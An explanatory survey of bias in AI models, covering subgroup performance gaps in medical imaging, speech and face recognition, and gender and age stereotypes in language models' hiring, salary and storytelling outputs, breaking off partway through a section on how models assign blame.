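# Bias in AI models by gender, age, religion, ethnicity and place, in civilian and military use

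## What bias in a model means and how average accuracy hides it

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is biased if it systematically works worse for some people, places or conditions than for others, or treats people differently because of who they are. Researchers have measured bias in programs that read X-rays, transcribe speech and give career advice, and governments worry about it in software that helps armed forces choose targets. The people affected may differ from others in gender, age, religion, ethnicity, nationality, caste or country. A subgroup consists of the people or cases a model handles that share one of these attributes, for example women, patients over 60, or images from one country.

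A model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build one that detects an enlarged heart, developers feed it many thousands of chest X-rays, each labelled to show whether the heart is enlarged. A training procedure compares the model's guesses with the labels and responds to mistakes by slightly adjusting the strengths of the model's internal connections, called its "weights". The developers then test the finished model on X-rays not used in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a larger version of this process for the language models behind chatbots. Developers first train these models on billions or trillions of examples, a stage called pre-training, and then adjust them in post-training to follow instructions and avoid unwanted answers. A model can learn only what its examples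 contain, and the survey notes that current systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data.

### A neutral word and an unfavourable one

In statistics, bias is error that leans consistently in one direction, unlike random error, which averages out. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) start from this definition in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, and add that some bias in AI is purposeful and beneficial. For example, a shop's recommendation system leans towards what the customer already likes, which customers usually want.

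*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025, distinguishes two senses of bias. In the neutral sense, a system is biased whenever it leans towards some characteristic, environment or behaviour, and the lean may be deliberate. For example, an autonomous weapon built to attack one type of enemy tank is biased towards that tank. In the narrower sense, only an unfair lean counts as bias. SIPRI adopts the narrower sense because that is the kind of bias governments have complained about. It defines bias as an unintended inclination towards or against groups of people that is systemic and unfair.

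Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, trace the disagreement to people's reasons for caring about bias. Those who want reliable systems tend to use the neutral sense, and those who worry about discrimination tend to use the loaded one. Their example of the neutral sense is a self-driving car that drives better in London because it learned from London data. That bias is not unfair in itself. If the maker sold the same car in Lagos with the same promise of safety, the bias would be the same, but pedestrians in Lagos would bear a risk that those in London do not. Whether a bias is unfair depends a good deal on where people use the system and what its makers have told them.

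### The performance gap and the treatment gap

A performance gap is a difference between subgroups in how often the model is right. In *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading in Bambara*, Dembele, Diarra and colleagues (2026) adapted a speech recogniser for a reading app that follows children as they read aloud in Bambara, a Malian language. The usual measure for such a program is the word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Their best version made 22 errors per 100 words overall and 29 per 100 for children under 10. Extra training had roughly halved the error rate for these youngest readers, from 56 per 100, but it was still the highest of any age group.

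The size of that gap is uncertain. The test had 93 utterances from children under 10, against 527 from those aged 10 to 15, and only eleven children read for it, so the figure for the youngest comes from a few voices at most. The direction of the gap is easier to believe. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* that children's speech differs from adults' in pitch, articulation and linguistic complexity. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) lists age among the speaker traits that lower performance, even as the best recognisers average about 4.4 errors per 100 words on standard tests. The Malian team also tried the app in ten classroom trials, all with children aged 10 or older, and evaluators judged it suitable for continued use in nine of them.

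A treatment gap is a difference in a model's output for two cases that differ only in group membership. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) described job candidates to four language models and asked what salary each candidate should aim for. They changed only the first name and pronouns, keeping qualifications, experience and occupation the same. Across 80,000 queries, all four models recommended higher targets for the men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the direction of the gap is a firmer finding than its size. The models also gave remote work and parental leave a higher priority for women and stock options a higher priority for men, though no prompt mentioned children or preferences.

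Nobody can look up the salary a candidate ought to request, so accuracy has no clear meaning for advice of this kind. The gap appears only when somebody compares the two answers (a matched-pair test). A model can therefore do very well on every accuracy test and still have a large treatment gap. A model can also have an accuracy gap without any attitude towards the group affected, as when the Malian recogniser gets nine-year-olds' words wrong.

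*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also separates "disparate performance" from biased associations and stereotypes. It grades how fully developers and outsiders report on these and five other social impacts, on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64, and developers' reporting on bias had declined over time. American law makes a loosely similar distinction between disparate treatment (treating a person less favourably because of a protected trait) and disparate impact (a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harms a group). *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) stresses that under European Union law a statistical disparity does not by itself amount to discrimination. It may be enough to shift the burden of proof onto whoever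 uses the system, but the courts decide whether there was discrimination.

### Race, ethnicity, nationality, religion and caste

Race sorts people by supposed ancestry and visible features such as skin colour. Ethnicity refers to shared descent, language or culture. Nationality is legal membership of a state. Religion is a matter of belief and practice, and very often of family. Caste is a hereditary social rank, chiefly in South Asia, that has traditionally governed whom a person may marry and what work they do.

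These attributes often overlap. A Kurd may hold Turkish, Iraqi or German nationality. Caste has its roots in Hindu society but also affects many South Asian Christians and Muslims, and a single surname can indicate religion, caste and region. Schwartz and colleagues add that racial and ethnic categories vary from place to place and over time, and that skin type is a poor guide to either. American employment law nevertheless lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin as separate grounds. Measuring them separately is useful because a model may perform equally well across races but badly for one religion. Race has a large literature of its own, so it is covered here only where a study compares it with another attribute.

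A developer has only a record of the attribute, and Grazioso and colleagues observe that this record may be missing or that someone may have inferred it from a proxy. A proxy is a variable that stands in for another, as a name can for religion or a postcode for ethnicity. Because proxies can remain in the data, deleting the attribute does not guarantee that the bias is removed.

### Two kinds of error, and the base rate

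A model that answers yes or no can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a yes where the truth is no, such as a healthy heart that the model labels as enlarged. A false negative is a no where the truth is yes. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model labels yes, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it labels no. The base rate is the share of a population that has the condition the model is meant to detect.

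Accuracy combines all of this into one figure, which can hide a high rate of missed cases. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to find enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Accuracy was 87% and specificity 94%, but sensitivity was 47%, so the model missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. These figures imply a base rate of about 15%, or 150 enlarged hearts per 1,000 X-rays. The model finds about 70 of them and misses 80. It correctly clears about 800 of the other 850 X-rays and raises 50 false alarms. It is therefore right about 870 times, 800 of them on normal hearts, while a program that called every heart normal would be right 850 times.

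The base rate also affects comparisons between subgroups. In the same test, accuracy was 91% for patients up to 60 and 84% for older ones. The model performed worse on the older patients, with lower sensitivity (45% against 51%) and lower specificity (92% against 95%). But the published rates also imply that about 17% of the older group's X-rays showed an enlarged heart, against about 9% in the younger group. Since the model is much better at recognizing healthy hearts than enlarged ones, it makes more mistakes in a group where the condition is more common. If the condition had been as rare among the older patients as among the younger, their accuracy would have been about 88%, so roughly half of the seven-point gap comes from how common the condition is.

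The two errors also do different harm. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (Alsayed, 2026) discusses face recognition in policing, where a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion and a false negative lets a wanted person go unrecognised. Two subgroups can have identical accuracy while one has mainly false positives and the other mainly false negatives. In the paper's baseline evaluation, overall accuracy was about 75%, but the system missed from 11% to 50% of true cases, depending on the age group, and wrongly flagged from 25% to 46% of non-cases. Fairness criteria differ on which of these rates should be equal across groups.

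### How the average hides a failure

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. Each subgroup contributes its accuracy multiplied by its share of the cases:

overall accuracy = (share of group A × accuracy in group A) + (share of group B × accuracy in group B) + …

Suppose 95% of cases belong to a large group on which a model is right 96% of the time, and the other 5% to a small group on which it is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.942, or 94.2%. Someone who sees only that number can't tell this model from one that is right 94.2% of the time for both groups. In 10,000 cases, the model makes 380 mistakes on the large group and 200 on the small one, so the small group accounts for 5% of the cases but about a third of the errors. Even if the model were wrong about every case in the small group, its overall accuracy would still be 91.2%.

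Developers who judge a model by its average accuracy have little reason to fix the problem. Raising accuracy on the large group by one percentage point raises the average by 0.95 points. Getting the same gain from the small group would take a 19-point improvement, from 60% to 79%. Training also favours the large group, because it lowers total error and most of the error it can remove is in the common cases. Even with a sound dataset, bias can arise when a single model serves everyone although some subgroup would need a different one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this aggregation bias.

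The obvious remedy is to publish figures for each subgroup, but developers often do not. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the US in which fewer than 19% came with any information on age subgroups. A breakdown helps little if it uses the wrong subgroups. The researchers' own model was right for 88% of men and 87% of women, but when they used an algorithm to group the X-rays by similarity, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 clusters. In the worst cluster, the model had classified nearly every heart as enlarged. Figures for small subgroups are also noisy, so careful testers report confidence intervals with them.

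An average also holds only for the mix of cases that produced it. If the imaginary model were moved to a district where the small group makes up half of the cases, its accuracy would drop to 78% even though the model hadn't changed. This is a simple form of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. The cases themselves can also differ, with other cameras, accents or diseases. They can even change over time in one place. SIPRI uses the term "data drift" for this change in wars that last long enough for the population under observation to stop resembling the training data.

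Bias can enter a model at several stages. Data collection determines which subgroups the examples cover, and how well. Labels may be wrong more often for one group than for another, which is called label bias. During training, the model can learn unintended associations between groups and traits. Post-training may weaken those associations, leave them unchanged or overcorrect. Using the model in a new setting can then create a gap between groups that was absent in the developers' tests.

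## Too few examples: women, children, older people and poorer countries in image data

People usually build image collections from pictures that a hospital, an agency or a website already has, so some groups supply far fewer pictures than others. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, examined who the patients were in the X-rays they selected from three large public collections. Women supplied only 34% of the selected images from CheXpert, a Californian collection, and patients under 40 supplied only 6% of those from PadChest, a Spanish one. Models often make more errors on groups with few examples, but they also do badly on some groups that supply half of the images or more, and do well on others that supply hardly any.

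### How scarcity turns into errors

A model that detects skin cancer or pneumonia from images has to learn which differences between images are signs of disease and which are ordinary variation. If it has few examples of a group, it can easily mistake a chance pattern in them for a general rule. More examples help, but each one helps less than the last. For example, if the avoidable part of a group's error rate is 16 percentage points with 100 images and halves whenever the number of images quadruples, it falls to 8 points with 400 images, 4 with 1,600 and 1 with 25,600. Going from 100 to 200 images cuts the error by almost 5 points, while going from 25,600 to 51,200 cuts it by about 0.3. The number of images from a group can therefore matter more than the group's share of the total.

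A group's share of the images also matters, because training lowers the average error, which depends more on larger groups. This harms the small group, but only when the same visual cues don't work for everyone. For example, a change to the model might raise accuracy by 1 point in a group with 95% of the images and lower it by 10 points in a group with 5%. Average accuracy would still rise by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points, so training would favour the change.

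Most classifiers produce a score, and the last step is to choose a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Developers usually choose it using all cases together, so it suits the groups that supply most of the cases. Rafferty and Rajan set one threshold per finding this way, then examined each age group separately. In ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), patients over 65 supplied 12% of the images. For them, average sensitivity was 92% but specificity was only 10%, so the model raised false alarms on about nine in ten of the images without the finding. For patients aged 40 to 64, the figures were 90% and 72%.

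A better threshold would have only partly helped the older patients, because the model was also bad at telling sick from healthy among them. Researchers often measure this ability by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The model's AUC was 61% for the over-65s and 94% for the middle group. Since AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, a study that reports only AUC can miss the harm a badly placed threshold does.

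### Changing the share of women

The best-known test of under-representation in medical images comes from *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained models to recognise 14 chest conditions in the 112,120 X-rays of the NIH collection. They varied the share of women's images in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, while keeping the amount of training data the same and the number of cases of each disease equal for men and women. They ran the experiment 20 times with different random splits and scored the models on men and women separately.

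Models trained only on men did consistently worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training images, models performed significantly worse on that sex, averaged over all the diseases, than they did with an equal mix. The same tendency appeared with three network designs and in CheXpert. The most useful result for anyone who builds a dataset is that replacing half of the images in an all-female training set with images of men caused no detectable drop in performance on women, as one would expect from diminishing returns in a collection of this size.

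The share of women did not explain every gap, however. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment on both collections with 0%, 50% and 100% women. Some patients had as many as 184 X-rays, so the researchers kept only one per patient. The share of women still affected the results, strongly for some diseases. But in the NIH images, the models detected a collapsed lung better in men than in women even after training on women alone. In the CheXpert images, they detected it better in women.

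A biological difference between the sexes should produce the same gap in both collections. Breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed on an X-ray, so Weng and colleagues tested whether it explained the gap by cropping the lower two fifths off every image. Scores fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also tested models on the collection they had not been trained on. Large gaps in detecting a collapsed lung appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the model was trained on, which suggests that the cause lay in those images rather than in the training mix.

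Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found that a likely cause was chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. They had an algorithm sort the X-rays into clusters, and the clusters on which the model did best and worst differed in the presence of drains. The model gave higher scores to X-rays with a drain whether or not the lung was collapsed, so to some extent it was detecting patients who had already been treated. Researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut because it predicts the label without being a sign of the disease.

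In the NIH images, 49.5% of men with a collapsed lung had a drain, against 42.8% of women, which made the men's cases easier to detect. In CheXpert, drains were about equally common among men and women with the condition. But among patients without it, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain, which would cause more false alarms for men. This fits the reversal that Weng and colleagues had seen. When Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common in men and women in a CheXpert test set, the gap in AUC was no longer statistically significant. Only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, so this does not show that the gap had vanished. Still, the result explains why adding women's X-rays did not help, since the model could go on using drains.

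Label errors can also make a model less accurate for one group, even when the groups are equally represented in the data. Software extracted most of the labels in these collections from radiologists' written reports, and it can mislabel a report of no pneumonia as pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check 240 images. Each agreed with only about half of the labels overall (49% to 59%, depending on the radiologist and the collection), and with 15% to 45% of the pneumonia labels. If such errors are more common in one group, a model will learn that group's cases less well, and testers will also misjudge its accuracy for that group. Rafferty and Rajan did not break the review down by sex, so it can't show whether bad labels contribute to the gaps between men and women.

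They attribute their own gaps mainly to under-representation, but their figures only partly support this. In CheXpert, where women were a minority, the AUC was lower for women than for men (80% against 85%). It was also lower for women in PadChest (91% against 96%), although they supplied 53% of the images. Patients over 65 supplied 63% of PadChest and had an AUC of 82%, while those aged 40 to 64 supplied 31% and had an AUC of 97%. In the enlarged-heart test by Bissoto and colleagues, women supplied only 41% of the images, yet the model found 46% of their enlarged hearts, against 48% of men's.

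### Age gaps that survive balancing

Skin images allow a cleaner comparison between sex and age. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) started from 35,884 images and built training sets with exact proportions of men, women and age groups, and with malignant lesions making up half of each set. They then tested the models on balanced sets.

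Differences in accuracy between the sexes largely followed the mix of training images. A standard model did clearly better on men when men supplied 95% or 100% of the images. It did about equally well on both sexes when the mix was even or mostly female, and somewhat better on women when it was trained only on women. A 5% share of the images was therefore enough to prevent a gap for men but not for women. The researchers suspect that a model trained on one sex picks up cues such as hair density and skin texture, which work less well on the other. They compare their result with an earlier test of a commercial model, which was also trained mostly on men but showed no significant sex gap. That model was trained on more than 150,000 images, against a few thousand here, so its data may have included enough women despite their small share.

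Changing the mix of ages in the training data did not remove the age gaps. The models did best on patients aged 50 or under, and accuracy generally fell with age. This was true even when 35% of the training images came from patients over 80 and only 5% from those aged 50 or under. A likely reason is that wrinkles, pigment changes and visible blood vessels make signs of cancer harder to see on older skin. If that is right, adding more images of older patients can close only part of the gap. It did help somewhat, as the models did better on patients in their seventies when trained on a balanced set than on a mostly young one.

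Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests, and their mostly older training set was about half the size of the mostly younger one (2,348 images against 4,740), so comparisons between the two sets are not very reliable. The order of the age groups within each set is more reliable, because the same model was tested on every age group.

Models sometimes perform better for women than for men. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, Klingenberg and colleagues (2023) trained a model on brain scans from equal numbers of men and women, and it recognised Alzheimer’s markedly better in women.

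### Predicting when a group's share matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict which groups need more examples. They trained a model on a random sample, then trained it further on one of eleven sets of equal size, in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They used chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, and split the data by age, sex, ethnicity, camera view and other attributes.

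The results varied widely. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether its further training used only old patients or none. A skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training left out that source. The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Some groups that were rare at the start gained nothing from a larger share of the training data, and neither did some of the groups on which the model had done worst.

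Alloula and colleagues propose that whether images of one group help a model with another depends on how similarly the model represents the two groups. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a final step turns this list into a yes or a no. If men and women with the same diagnosis have very similar representations, training the final step on images of men also helps it classify images of women, but if their representations are very different, it needs examples of both.

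To measure the separation, the researchers use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of representations. It is 0 if the groups overlap completely and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Take two models that share the same representations and differ only in the mix of groups used to train the final step. If the distance between the groups, among cases with the same label, is at most ε, the researchers prove that:

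difference in accuracy on a group ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

When the condition is equally common in both groups, each model's accuracy on a group lies within ε of its overall accuracy. If two models are equally accurate overall, their accuracies on that group can therefore differ by at most 2ε. With an ε of 0.02, changing the mix can move a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

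In the experiments, groups with greater separation did depend more on their share of the data. Sex, age and ethnicity usually produced less separation than technical differences such as X-ray angle. When the team adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by view or procedure raised accuracy by about 3 points.

The findings do not show that absent groups are safe. The starting model had already been trained on a random sample of every group, so even a group with a 0% share in the later round was not new to it. The effects were stronger in models trained from scratch. The researchers also warn against using their findings as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

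### From adults to children

Children are often missing from the data entirely, because developers have built most chest X-ray models on images of adults. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, measured how such models perform on children's X-rays. The adult images came from VinDr-CXR, which has 18,000 X-rays, and the children's images came from PediCXR, which has 9,125. They reduced the labels in both datasets to five: no finding, pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour and other diseases.

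They tested two conventional image networks and six foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. The researchers adapted each model in three ways, retraining only its final step, its final step and last block of layers, or the whole network. They used only adult X-rays for this retraining. The table gives the AUC in per cent, averaged over the five labels, for retraining only the final step and for retraining the whole network.

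| Model | Original training data | Adults, final step retrained | Children, final step retrained | Adults, whole model retrained | Children, whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Everyday photos | 78 | 56 | 88 | 66 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Everyday photos | 74 | 47 | 75 | 51 |
| CLIP | Everyday photos with text | 73 | 53 | 82 | 69 |
| DINOv2 | Everyday photos | 83 | 57 | 85 | 71 |
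| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images with text | 85 | 75 | 86 | 72 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images with text | 92 | 79 | 92 | 77 |
| BioViL-T | X-rays with reports | 81 | 39 | 88 | 68 |
| RAD-DINO | X-rays only | 92 | 79 | 93 | 79 |
| Average | | 82 | 61 | 86 | 69 |

Every model scored at least 10 points lower on children than on adults. Retraining the whole network raised the average score on children from 61% to 69% and narrowed the average gap from about 22 points to 17. Most of that gain came from models that had started with low scores. BioViL-T had been worse than guessing on children and improved by 29 points, while MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP got slightly worse. A model's score on adults was a poor guide to its score on children. With only the final step retrained, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP were 2 points apart on adults and 18 points apart on children.

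The two tests differed in more than age. The images came from different collections, and a single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray, while three labelled each adult image used for training. Some diseases were also rare among the children, which makes their scores less certain. Changing the collection can lower performance just as much without a deliberate change of age group. When Rafferty and Rajan tested a network trained on PadChest on other collections, its AUC fell from 94% to 81% on the NIH images and to 65% on CheXpert. The benchmark therefore shows that developers can't assume an adult model will work on children, but not how much of the loss is due to the children's anatomy.

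Images of children can help even without labels. Inácio and colleagues cite a study in which Tang and colleagues used unlabelled X-rays of children to adapt a model trained on adults, raising its AUC on children from 89% to 96%.

### Faces: one threshold for everyone

A face recognition program scores how similar two photos are. If the score is above a threshold, the program treats the photos as showing the same person. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people. In 2019, NIST, the US standards institute, reported that the accuracy of most face recognition algorithms varied between demographic groups. It found more false positives among women than among men, and more among children and the elderly than among middle-aged adults.

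NIST now publishes *FRTE Demographics*, a running comparison of the algorithms that developers submit, with tables last updated in March 2025. NIST sets a single threshold for each algorithm, at which it wrongly matches 3 pairs of faces in 100,000 overall, then calculates this error rate separately for groups defined by sex, five age bands and five regions of birth. Both people in each pair have the same sex, age band and region, which makes the test harder than comparing random strangers. The tables show how many times higher the rate is in the worst group than in the best, for women than for men, and for people over 65 than for those aged about 20 to 35.

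NIST explains that false positive rates differ between groups when an algorithm gives one group higher similarity scores than another. This can happen when the training images include too few people from a group. Even a small difference in scores can greatly increase false positives because the threshold is far out in the tail of the score distribution. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve. A false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 then puts the threshold about four standard deviations above the average. If one group's scores are half a standard deviation higher, its rate rises to about 22 in 100,000, roughly seven times as high.

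The difference between groups grows when police or border guards search for a face in a large database by making many one-to-one comparisons. If each comparison is independent, a search through 10,000 faces has a 26% chance of producing at least one false match at the lower rate and an 89% chance at the higher rate. NIST notes that some search programs work differently and need separate tests.

False negatives depend much more on the quality of the photo. One of NIST's examples is a camera that isn't adjusted for very tall or short people and so photographs their faces at an angle. A camera set for a man of average height could therefore cause more false negatives for women and children. More training images might help the algorithm recognize faces at such angles, but moving the camera is simpler.

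### Objects and buildings in poorer countries

Household objects look different in rich and poor homes. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested six publicly available recognition systems on photos of household items from many countries. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with a monthly income below $50 than for those above $3,500. Some objects took an unfamiliar form, and others appeared in unfamiliar places, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. A system that has learned to expect dish soap in a plastic bottle beside a kitchen tap may miss a bar of soap in a bowl. The tested systems are long out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence of how today's image models perform.

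Programs that read aerial photos have a similar problem with buildings. PLACE's *AI Has a Geography Problem* describes models that were trained largely on North American images and sometimes classified Caribbean houses as parking lots. Caribbean houses often have flat concrete roofs to withstand hurricanes, while most houses in the training images had pitched roofs. PLACE also expects difficulties in the informal settlements of Abuja, Nigeria, where buildings stand close together and their edges are hard to make out.

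The roof example fits the way under-representation works, but it is only an anecdote. PLACE gives no error rates, and it has an interest in the demand for such images because it collects aerial and street-level images with governments in Africa, the Caribbean, the Pacific and South Asia. Such errors could still cause harm. If a model like this counted damaged homes after a hurricane, it would miss every one it mistook for a parking lot.

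## Gender and age in language models: stereotypes learned and preferences reversed

A model can misjudge a group despite having many examples of it if those examples are misleading. Online images show many women, for instance, but the women look younger than the men, although working women and men in the United States are about the same age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) traces this stereotype from the web to the scores that ChatGPT gave job applicants. Many newer models partly depart from such stereotypes. They prefer women for jobs and blame men more than women for the same conduct, though at least one also recommends higher salaries for men.

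### One stereotype, from web images to résumé scores

Guilbeault and colleagues collected nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, Flickr, YouTube and the film database IMDb. People judged the age and sex of each face in some of these sets, and software did in others. Because the stereotype could have biased either set of judgments, the researchers also used photos of celebrities whose true ages are public. Female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

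Celebrities are not typical workers, and film studios may really hire younger women. To find out whether online images misrepresent ordinary workers, the researchers matched 867 of their Google search terms to occupations in the US census. The census has no figures that combine age and sex for single occupations, so they compared whole industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but in Google's images the men were older. The same reversal appeared in production and service work. They also report that men looked older than women more often in occupations with higher status and pay, but these correlations were only about 0.1, so status and pay each explain about 1% of the variation.

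Text contains the same association. The researchers measured where the language model GPT-2 Large placed 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on a scale from female to male and another from young to old. The two positions had a correlation of 0.87, so words the model linked to men also tended strongly to be linked to older age. Eight other language models showed a similar pattern. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is very small by present standards, so this result is better evidence about text on the web than about current chatbots.

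Seeing pictures of people in an occupation can change beliefs about their average age. In an experiment that 459 Americans completed, one group searched Google Images for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each occupation, and estimated the average age of people in it. A control group made the same estimates after uploading pictures of unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Compared with the control group, participants estimated an average age 1.75 years lower after uploading a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after uploading a picture of a man.

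However, the participants chose their own pictures, so someone who already imagined an occupation as young and female could have picked an image to match. The control group offers a partial check. Its members also gave ages about 2 years lower for occupations they believed to be mostly female. The gap was 0.84 years wider among those who had uploaded pictures of workers, which suggests that the pictures strengthened an association people already made.

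The last part of the study used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in June 2024. The model wrote 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names with similar popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The applicants it invented for female names were 1.6 years younger than those for male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. The model then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's, so older men scored highest.

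The résumés differed, so this was not a matched-pair test. Part of a woman's lower score could reflect the shorter career the model invented for her. An employer who feeds in real résumés would avoid that part of the problem, but a woman who asks a chatbot to draft her résumé might not. The effect was also small, with predicted scores for men and women aged 20 to 80 all between about 94 and 98.

Young women scored higher than young men, so the study doesn't show a general preference for men. Comparing only the average man with the average woman could miss a preference that reverses with age. In Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, Guilbeault says companies typically tackle one bias at a time and so overlook combinations such as age and gender.

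### Avoiding gender in children's stories

If a developer tries to avoid gender stereotypes by having a model leave gender out, the characters that still have a gender may be mostly male. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a University of Washington study that asked six models to continue a story in which an animal says it must go to a farm, a kitchen, a river or a store. In 23,800 answers, 57% of the characters had no gender, 41% were male and 2% were female, so about 95% of the characters with a gender were male.

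GPT-5.1 made 65% of the animals in its stories male, while Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, made 12% male and 85% neutral. Few animals were female in any model's stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share, at 4%. People also favored males over females, but to a lesser degree. When 1,300 participants continued similar stories, they made every kind of animal male more often than female.

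Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that companies use neutral wording to avoid bias when gender is unclear. She calls this a hypothesis because outsiders can't inspect how most of these models were trained.

### Hiring: women preferred, men offered more

Most of the evidence suggests that language models favour women when judging named job applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared thirteen models' answers to résumés under male and female names. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, was the only one that significantly favoured men, answering yes to them 1.9 percentage points more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in favour of women, at 5.8 points.

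Language models can favor women in hiring and still offer them lower pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) gave models 120 real résumés under different names, asking separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. Across all models, women were about 14% more likely to get the job, and nearly all the models rated them as better qualified. Yet most of the models offered women less money. The largest gap was in one model's offers in consulting, where women got 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. Averaged over all industries, the gap was under 3 cents.

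The models never saw their earlier answers, so they can't have been trading a lower salary against a better chance of the job. Possibly they draw on different training text for each question. Real women earn less than men on average, and a model that predicts a typical salary may reproduce that gap, while there is no such statistic for a question about merit. Nobody has tested this explanation in these models. The paper appeared in 2026, but it builds on a 2024 thesis and used models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. GPT-4 and Gemini were also exceptions to the pattern of lower pay for women.

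Newer models have shown the same contradiction in separate studies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 American résumés that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rewritten in the standard Japanese format. The models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 for two jobs, under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. With three versions of the instructions, this took 43,200 calls. In the basic version, résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, equivalent to one extra point for about one in six of them.

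The preference for women was strongest in GPT-4o. In Llama 3.3 70B it was too small to be statistically significant, although the researchers describe the overall result as robust across all five models. Women also scored higher for "Japanese workplace cultural fit", even though they hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan. The preference was similar for doctors, nurses, secretaries and finance managers, so the models were not just matching women to jobs that women usually do. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference, but removing the names almost eliminated the gap.

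Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly preferred women in this test. In the salary experiment by Born, Curhan and Bowles, the same model favoured men the most. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap in both studies, favouring women in one and men in the other. Two models are too few for a general rule, and the studies used different languages and jobs. Still, an employer could reach opposite conclusions about Claude Sonnet 4.6 by testing only its hiring scores or only its salary advice.

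### More blame for men

In personal conflicts, the gaps can be much larger. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test, GAMA-Bench, from 1,298 accounts of bad behaviour. They gave each account to ten models twice, once with a male narrator and once with a female narrator. In one account, the narrator has secretly listened to a partner's private recordings and asks whether this was reasonable. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the ten models, then rated how much blame and empathy each answer contained.

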